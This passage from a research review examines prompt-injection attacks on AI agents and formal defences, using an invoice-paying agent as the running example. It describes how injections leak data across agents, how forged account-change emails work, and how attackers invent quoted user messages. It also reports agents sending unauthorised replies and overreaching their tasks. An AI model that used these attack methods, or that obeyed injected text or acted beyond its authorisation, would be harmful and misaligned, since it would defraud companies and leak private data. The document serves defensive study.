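A guarantee based on tracking holds only where the software tracks correctly. Garby and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL's tracking, which they illustrate with a private bank balance. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a flag to "rich", changes it to "poor" if the balance is low, and then sends an email if the flag is still "rich". CaMeL marks the flag as private only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so the flag stays marked as public and the email goes out,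 revealing to the recipient that the balance is high.

Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter and proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that it has no gaps of this type. The proof covers every program the model might write, but it doesn't rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes.

Tracking can also fail when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents correctly treated this text as untrusted data, but the coordinator then inserted it into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model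 read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data and making the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. These attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence. The argument from the system's design is therefore better evidence for the fix than the drop from 0.2% to 0.0%.

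### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

The classical standard for preventing leaks is noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on private data, whatever the outsider sends the agent. This is too strict for many useful agents. Suppose suppliers email the invoice agent to ask when they will be paid. The company wants the agent to reply with a date from the company's private ledger, but noninterference forbids it. An exception for payment dates would solve this case, but somebody would have to write such exceptions for every task.

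*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that differs only in that its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. Both agents follow the same plan and have the same private data and the same monitor, the software that allows or denies each tool call. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an outsider can use injections to tell apart two values of the private data, the outsider could also tell them apart by sending something to the reference agent.

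An injection might make the invoice agent send a supplier its payment date when the supplier hadn't asked. Relative security allows this because the supplier could have got the date by asking. If the injection also makes the agent send another supplier's bank details, the agent fails the test, since no email would make the reference agent reveal them.

The definition can be too permissive. Suppose an agent tells callers whether a PIN they guess is correct. A caller can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the whole PIN still counts as relatively secure, even though a normal query returns only a yes or no. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this case, and the main theorem's guarantee meets it.

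#### Withdrawing tools after the first untrusted read

According to the theorem, an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This holds for every plan, whichever texts the model obeys.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, there is no injection to obey. After that read, the monitor denies every injected call, and the reference agent waits while it does so. The monitor treats the planned calls the same way for both agents, so the outsider receives the same messages from each.

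If the agent loses its email tool only after reading an email and then a secret, an injection in the email can make it send the secret before losing the tool. Withdrawing the tool after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret is still too late to protect private data already in its memory.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- A trusted program carries out a plan written before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
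- Each injection causes a single call. An injection that could overwrite the plan's variables might put a secret into a message that the plan was going to send anyway.
- The times at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The outsider sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or any denied calls. The theorem also compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the outsider between reads, so it can miss a leak through the number of messages.
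- The run ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model can't keep obeying injections for ever.

Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude Code, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them. They include verdicts on 25 small example agents. Some of the leaks occur because an assumption fails in practice, for example when long-term memory carries an injected instruction into later sessions.

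The theorem covers only leaks, not other harmful actions such as paying a fraudster. If a forged invoice lists the fraudster's account and the plan pays whatever account is listed, the reference agent also pays the fraudster, so the comparison doesn't detect the harm. The theorem also doesn't measure usefulness. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call is relatively secure. An invoice agent that lost its payment tool after opening an invoice could never pay one.

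### Certificates for actions with several sources

An agent that must use outside information can check one source against another. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (September 2026) worked out when this is enough to justify an action such as a payment, in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*. They assume that an attacker can corrupt at most k independent parties. An action is feasible if it fits the user's request and the corruption of at most k parties could explain all the evidence against it.

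One paper proves that software that must never carry out a wrong action can act only when exactly one action is feasible. If two are feasible, the evidence is consistent with either being right, so choosing one would risk a mistake.

Suppose an attacker can corrupt one party, and three independent sources give a supplier's account. Two give account X and the third gives account Y. Only X is feasible, because Y could be correct only if two sources were corrupt. The agent can therefore pay X. If only two sources existed and they disagreed, both accounts would be feasible and the agent would have to refer the payment to a person. In general, paying correctly despite k corrupted parties requires more than 2k independent sources, while avoiding a wrong payment requires more than k. A single source is never enough unless the company has a trusted record to check it against.

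Sources are independent only if an attacker would have to corrupt them separately. An invoice and its covering email both come from the supplier's mailbox, so they count as one source. Pandey and colleagues measure independence as the smallest number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to affect every source. They found that independent confirmation is scarce. Among 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, about a quarter had two or more apparently independent authorities behind the listing, and about 15% had three or more. None of 450 software packages had three independent sources for its origin.

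For payments, they therefore use a different rule for each field. Sources must agree on who the payee is. The amount must match an authorised order within some tolerance. The account must be under the payee's name in the bank's records and appear on a list of approved accounts. The safety of the account number depends on the list and the bank's records, not on how many sources agree.

A realistic injection fooled four of the five current models tested, and an agent without the checks made the fraudulent payment in most attacks. The checks allowed no unsafe payment. However, they assume that the single model reading all the sources doesn't systematically misread them. If it does, its readings may agree on the same mistake.

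### One policy for the invoice agent

The company could combine these ideas in four rules:

1. The planning model writes the plan from the manager's request, before the agent opens any email.
2. The payment tool pays only suppliers in the vendor records, and only if the account on the invoice matches the record. The agent can't change the records.
3. A payment can't exceed the balance left on a purchase order that a manager has approved.
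4. After opening an email, the agent can't send messages outside the company until it starts a fresh session with no memory of the email.

The table follows 100 genuine invoices through these rules. The figures are invented, and each invoice appears under the first rule that stops it.

| Type of invoice | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, matching account, within the order | 78 | The agent can pay |
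| New supplier | 6 | Rule 2 blocks it |
| Known supplier with a new bank account | 3 | Rule 2 blocks it |
| No purchase order, such as an electricity bill | 7 | Rule 3 blocks it |
| Amount above the order, such as extra delivery charges | 4 | Rule 3 blocks it |
| The supplier must answer a question first | 2 | Rule 4 blocks the question |

A person has to deal with the 22 blocked invoices, even in a week with no attacks. If the agent also misreads three of the other 78, F is 25%. Policy C, the company's earlier choice, failed 15% of tasks, but its worst-case harm of 0.8% took only two attacks into account. Under the new rules, the rate of payments to unlisted accounts is zero whatever email the agent receives, as long as the records are right and the software enforces the rules.

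The agent can complete some of the blocked tasks if the company adds trusted information. For example, if the company records a monthly limit for each utility supplier, the agent can pay the seven bills that have no purchase order, and F falls to 18%. A manager could also approve blocked payments individually, but each approval has to specify the exact account and amount. Dongol shows that if a user approves only the next use of a tool, an injected call can use up the approval before the intended call does.

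### Harm within the rules

The vendor records are now an obvious target, because if a fraudster persuades an employee to add a false account, every later check will pass. A proof that the software enforces a rule doesn't show that the rule or the data it relies on is right.

Some requirements are also hard to write as a check on a single call. The company might want every payment over €10,000 to come after a second check of the order, or every disputed invoice to reach a person eventually. Nikolaou and colleagues turn the agent's plan into a diagram of its possible steps and use a program to check such rules on every path before the agent starts. In a simulated security team, this method caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They designed most of those plans to break rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what the method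 adds rather than how often CaMeL fails.

A fraudster can also do damage through payments that the rules allow. A forged invoice in a known supplier's name could make the company pay the real supplier €6,000 for goods that haven't arrived. Rule 3 limits the damage to the balance left on approved orders, which gives the company a nonzero worst-case bound in euros. An injection could also make the agent hide private information in a payment's reference. To prevent this, the software would have to generate the reference itself.

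False information is harder to handle when the task depends on it. Garby and colleagues let their planning model "endorse" particular untrusted values in advance for use in sensitive actions. With one model, Qwen3.7-plus, this raised the number of completed banking attempts from 30 to 36 out of 48. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both in the same task. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, this attack fails, but the agent also can't make a payment described in a genuine file. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) object to isolation in general for the same reason, since an agent that can't act on outside content will also ignore a genuine approval.

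## When harmful and legitimate inputs look the same

A supplier changes banks and emails the company its new account number. A fraudster sends the same email with a different number. If the agent has no way to find out who owns an account, training cannot teach it to accept the first email and reject the second. The limit on harm therefore sets a minimum rate at which the agent fails to complete legitimate tasks.

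### The smallest possible failure rate

Let p be the probability that the agent pays the new account after reading such an email. The genuine and forged emails look the same to the agent, so p is the same for both. If a fraudster wrote the email, the probability of harm is p. If the supplier wrote it, the agent fails the task with probability 1 − p. A harm bound of ε requires p ≤ ε, so the agent must fail at least 1 − ε of the genuine requests. If these make up a share q of all tasks, then

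> F(π) ≥ q(1 − ε)

Under the company's four rules, three invoices in 100 came from known suppliers with new bank accounts. Suppose an email is the only evidence for each change, so q is 3%. With ε at 1%, any agent fails at least 2.97% of all tasks, while the company's rule of blocking every changed account fails 3%. The best possible agent would thus pay only three more invoices in 10,000 than the rule does. With ε at 10%, it could pay 30 more than the rule does, but one forgery in ten would succeed.

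The derivation applies to a model of any size, with any training or memory. It requires the forgery to match the genuine email in everything the agent observes, including the sender's address and the earlier correspondence. Referring the payment to a person must also count as a failure, and the bound must hold for each attacked task. If ε instead limits average harm over all tasks, and a fraudster can forge only these 3%, p can be as high as one third and the minimum failure rate falls to 2%.

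Most forgeries differ slightly from the real thing. Let t be the total variation distance between what the agent observes in the genuine and forged cases, which is 0 if they look the same and 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. The probability of paying can differ between the two cases by at most t. If the agent pays forged requests with probability at most ε, it therefore fails to pay at least 1 − ε − t of the genuine ones. With t at 30% and ε at 1%, it fails to pay at least 69% of them.

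In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) use the same distance, t, to argue that language models can't perfectly separate instructions from data. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess about the source is wrong in a fraction ½(1 − t) of cases. They assume, rather than prove, that t is below 1 for the model's context-dependent internal states. They note that their theorem doesn't apply if a separate network processes untrusted text or an outside program authorises tool calls. Neither measure would be enough to tell whether the bank details are genuine, because the genuine email and the forged one both arrive as untrusted text.

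### Judging a request by its context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, a privacy theory that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, to the problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the theory as holding that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the context in which it was originally shared. For example, a supplier's bank details may go to the clerk who pays the supplier, but not to a competitor. An agent applying the theory would work out who is sending what to whom, and on whose authority, before judging whether the norms allow it.

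Many defences try to stop the agent from following any instruction it finds in data. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that a recipe's "bake at 350°F" and an attacker's "email all data" are both instructions from outside. A defence that filters only by source has to block both or allow both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email asking the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. Confirming helps the user if the client really is waiting, but the same email is an attack if an attacker made the client up.

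The theory doesn't supply the norms, which may be hard to identify in advance when an agent works across many services. Researchers also disagree about whether the theory needs revising for agents.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued informally for a limit in May 2026, and the November version of their paper includes a proof. The proof uses two situations that look the same to the agent, one where acting is appropriate and one where an attacker has imitated the first. The probability of carrying out the attack and the probability of blocking the appropriate action therefore add up to one, as p and 1 − p do for the invoice agent.

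### The paired emails

The experiments used 4,200 pairs of emails written by a language model. The emails in each pair are nearly identical apart from one clause. In one pair, a finance coordinator reminds Alex that an expense report is due. The harmless version invites Alex to have an assistant send a confirmation, while the attack version falsely claims that the assistant already has clearance to send one. The user's request also varies. It either authorises replies or asks only for something like a summary.

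Injection detectors did little better than guessing. Their AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack email higher than a random harmless one, ranged from 0.43 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

A model trained with SecAlign to ignore planted instructions sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the attack emails, compared with 54.0% for the model it was based on. The rates were almost as high for the neutral emails, at 85.1% and 49.8%, so the false claim added only three or four percentage points. The main difference was that the trained model sent more unauthorised replies, whether or not the email contained an attack.

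In an automated test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both attacker and target. For each of 150 scenarios in which the user hadn't authorised any replies, the attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts, with feedback after every attempt. The attack success rate rose from 0.67% with the original emails to 96.7%, and the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

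These results show serious weaknesses in current agents and detectors, but they aren't examples of the theoretical limit, because the emails in each pair are different and the user's request, which the attacker can't alter, determines the right answer. Software that withheld the email tool whenever the user asked only for a summary would have stopped all of these attacks without blocking any authorised reply. An agent with access to the user's sent mail could also have exposed many of the invented quotations by searching it. In the automated test, the target was instructed not to ask the user before sending.

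### Checking with the supposed sender

A phone call to the supplier gives the agent a new observation, so the genuine and forged cases no longer look the same. Suppose suppliers confirm 90% of genuine changes, and a fraudster gets a false confirmation 0.5% of the time. The agent can pay every confirmed change and stay within the 1% bound. It then fails 10% of the tasks with genuine changes, or 0.3% of all tasks, compared with 2.97% without the call.

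If the fraudster gets a false confirmation 2% of the time, the agent can pay only half of the confirmed changes. It then fails 55% of these tasks, or 1.65% of all tasks. A check is therefore much more useful when its error rate is below the harm bound.

The call takes time, and it has to go to a number from the company's records, because a number in the email might belong to the fraudster. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends that agents look for further evidence before they believe what they read, and found in experiments that this made false claims succeed less often. That works for public facts, but a supplier's new account number is unlikely to be public.

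Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each form of verification covers only some of them. For a payment, though, the company only needs to verify the account number. Whether the fraudster writes about a merger, an audit or a closed branch, the payment goes to the wrong place only if that number is false.

### Signed approvals

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the supplier signs its emails, a fraudster without the key can't produce the same input, so the derivation no longer applies to that supplier. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes that every prompt an agent receives carry a signature and a record of the earlier prompts it came from.

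The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures for purchases. A shopping agent prepares a "mandate" and obtains a signature for it through a trusted interface. Deterministic software, rather than a language model, must validate the mandate. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, describes mandates as signed objects that record what a user has authorised an agent to do.

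Signatures help only with the people who use them. If suppliers sign two thirds of the account changes, q falls from 3% to 1%, and the agent still has to fail at least 99% of the unsigned ones. Somebody also has to distribute the keys and replace stolen ones. A valid signature shows which key signed a message, not that its contents are true, so a clerk at the supplier could still be tricked into signing a false account number. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for signed records of what people delegate to agents, acknowledges a related limit, which is that it "does not prevent prompt injection at the semantic level".

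### Asking the user

Asking the user changes the derivation only if the user knows something the agent doesn't. A finance manager who sees a forged quotation of their own approval can recognise it as false. But the manager may know nothing about a supplier's new account beyond what is in the email, and then the manager is guessing instead of the agent. People make costly mistakes in these cases too. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025.

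People also tend to approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who had to approve or block each of 18 actions allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones but blocked only 59.6% of the unnecessary ones. If 40% of forgeries got past the manager, the agent could act on at most one approval in 40 to stay within a 1% bound. The comparison is rough because some of the unnecessary actions were nearly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Without that action, they approved 32% of the unnecessary ones.

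Another group set rules in advance and blocked even less. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions the assistant asked about.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger study, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands but missed the other 11%, well above a 1% bound.

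Developers can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figure was 24.3% when a person had to approve every consequential action, and 59.1% for an agent that tracked untrusted data and planned around the security rules. This agent can also ask the user to endorse a whole email once, instead of approving ten separate actions based on it, but one careless endorsement could then allow ten harmful actions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person always stops an attack, which looks optimistic given the other two studies.

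Users can also answer some questions in advance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email combined an authorised internal request with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34% of them, but in none after the user stated that external messages needed their approval. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

### Narrowing what the attacker can forge

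The derivation also fails if Δ contains no perfect forgery. A developer can prevent such forgeries, for example with a mail server that rejects outside messages sent under the company's own domain, or can assume that attackers can't write in certain places. The agent completes just as many tasks under this assumption, but it is no safer. If a fraudster takes over the supplier's real mailbox, the bound no longer applies.

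Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that earlier tests gave attackers too much power. In one AgentDojo task, the attacker's instruction appears in the main text of an honest person's website. In AgentDyn's version, an attacker can write only in the page's advertising banner, so the agent can use a text's location to judge it.

They also show that ignoring all outside instructions makes an agent less useful. Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL completed none of them, while an undefended GPT-4o completed 53.3%. This doesn't mean that q is 100%, because the attacker can't perfectly imitate most of those instructions. Meta-SecAlign completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against it in 9.0% of cases, so a trained model can tell many of the helpful instructions from the harmful ones. However, the attacks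 were fixed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks were weak against the latest models.

### Does the paper support its title?

The theorem in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* is correct, but it applies only where a genuine situation and an attack look identical to the agent. They state that it doesn't prove such a pair exists in every deployment. To extend the result to every available form of verification, they assume that each one leaves at least one such pair. The "always" in the title depends on this assumption, which neither the theorem nor the experiments establish.

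An agent can also avoid falling for the forgery by refusing every request it can't verify. Then p is zero, but the agent fails the genuine requests among them. The paper therefore supports the narrower claim that an agent receiving requests it can't verify must sometimes either obey an attacker or refuse an honest person. For the invoice company, refusing means failing at most three tasks in 100. An assistant that has to handle whatever arrives in an inbox without asking anyone would fail many more, and the paper's pessimistic conclusion is more convincing in that case.
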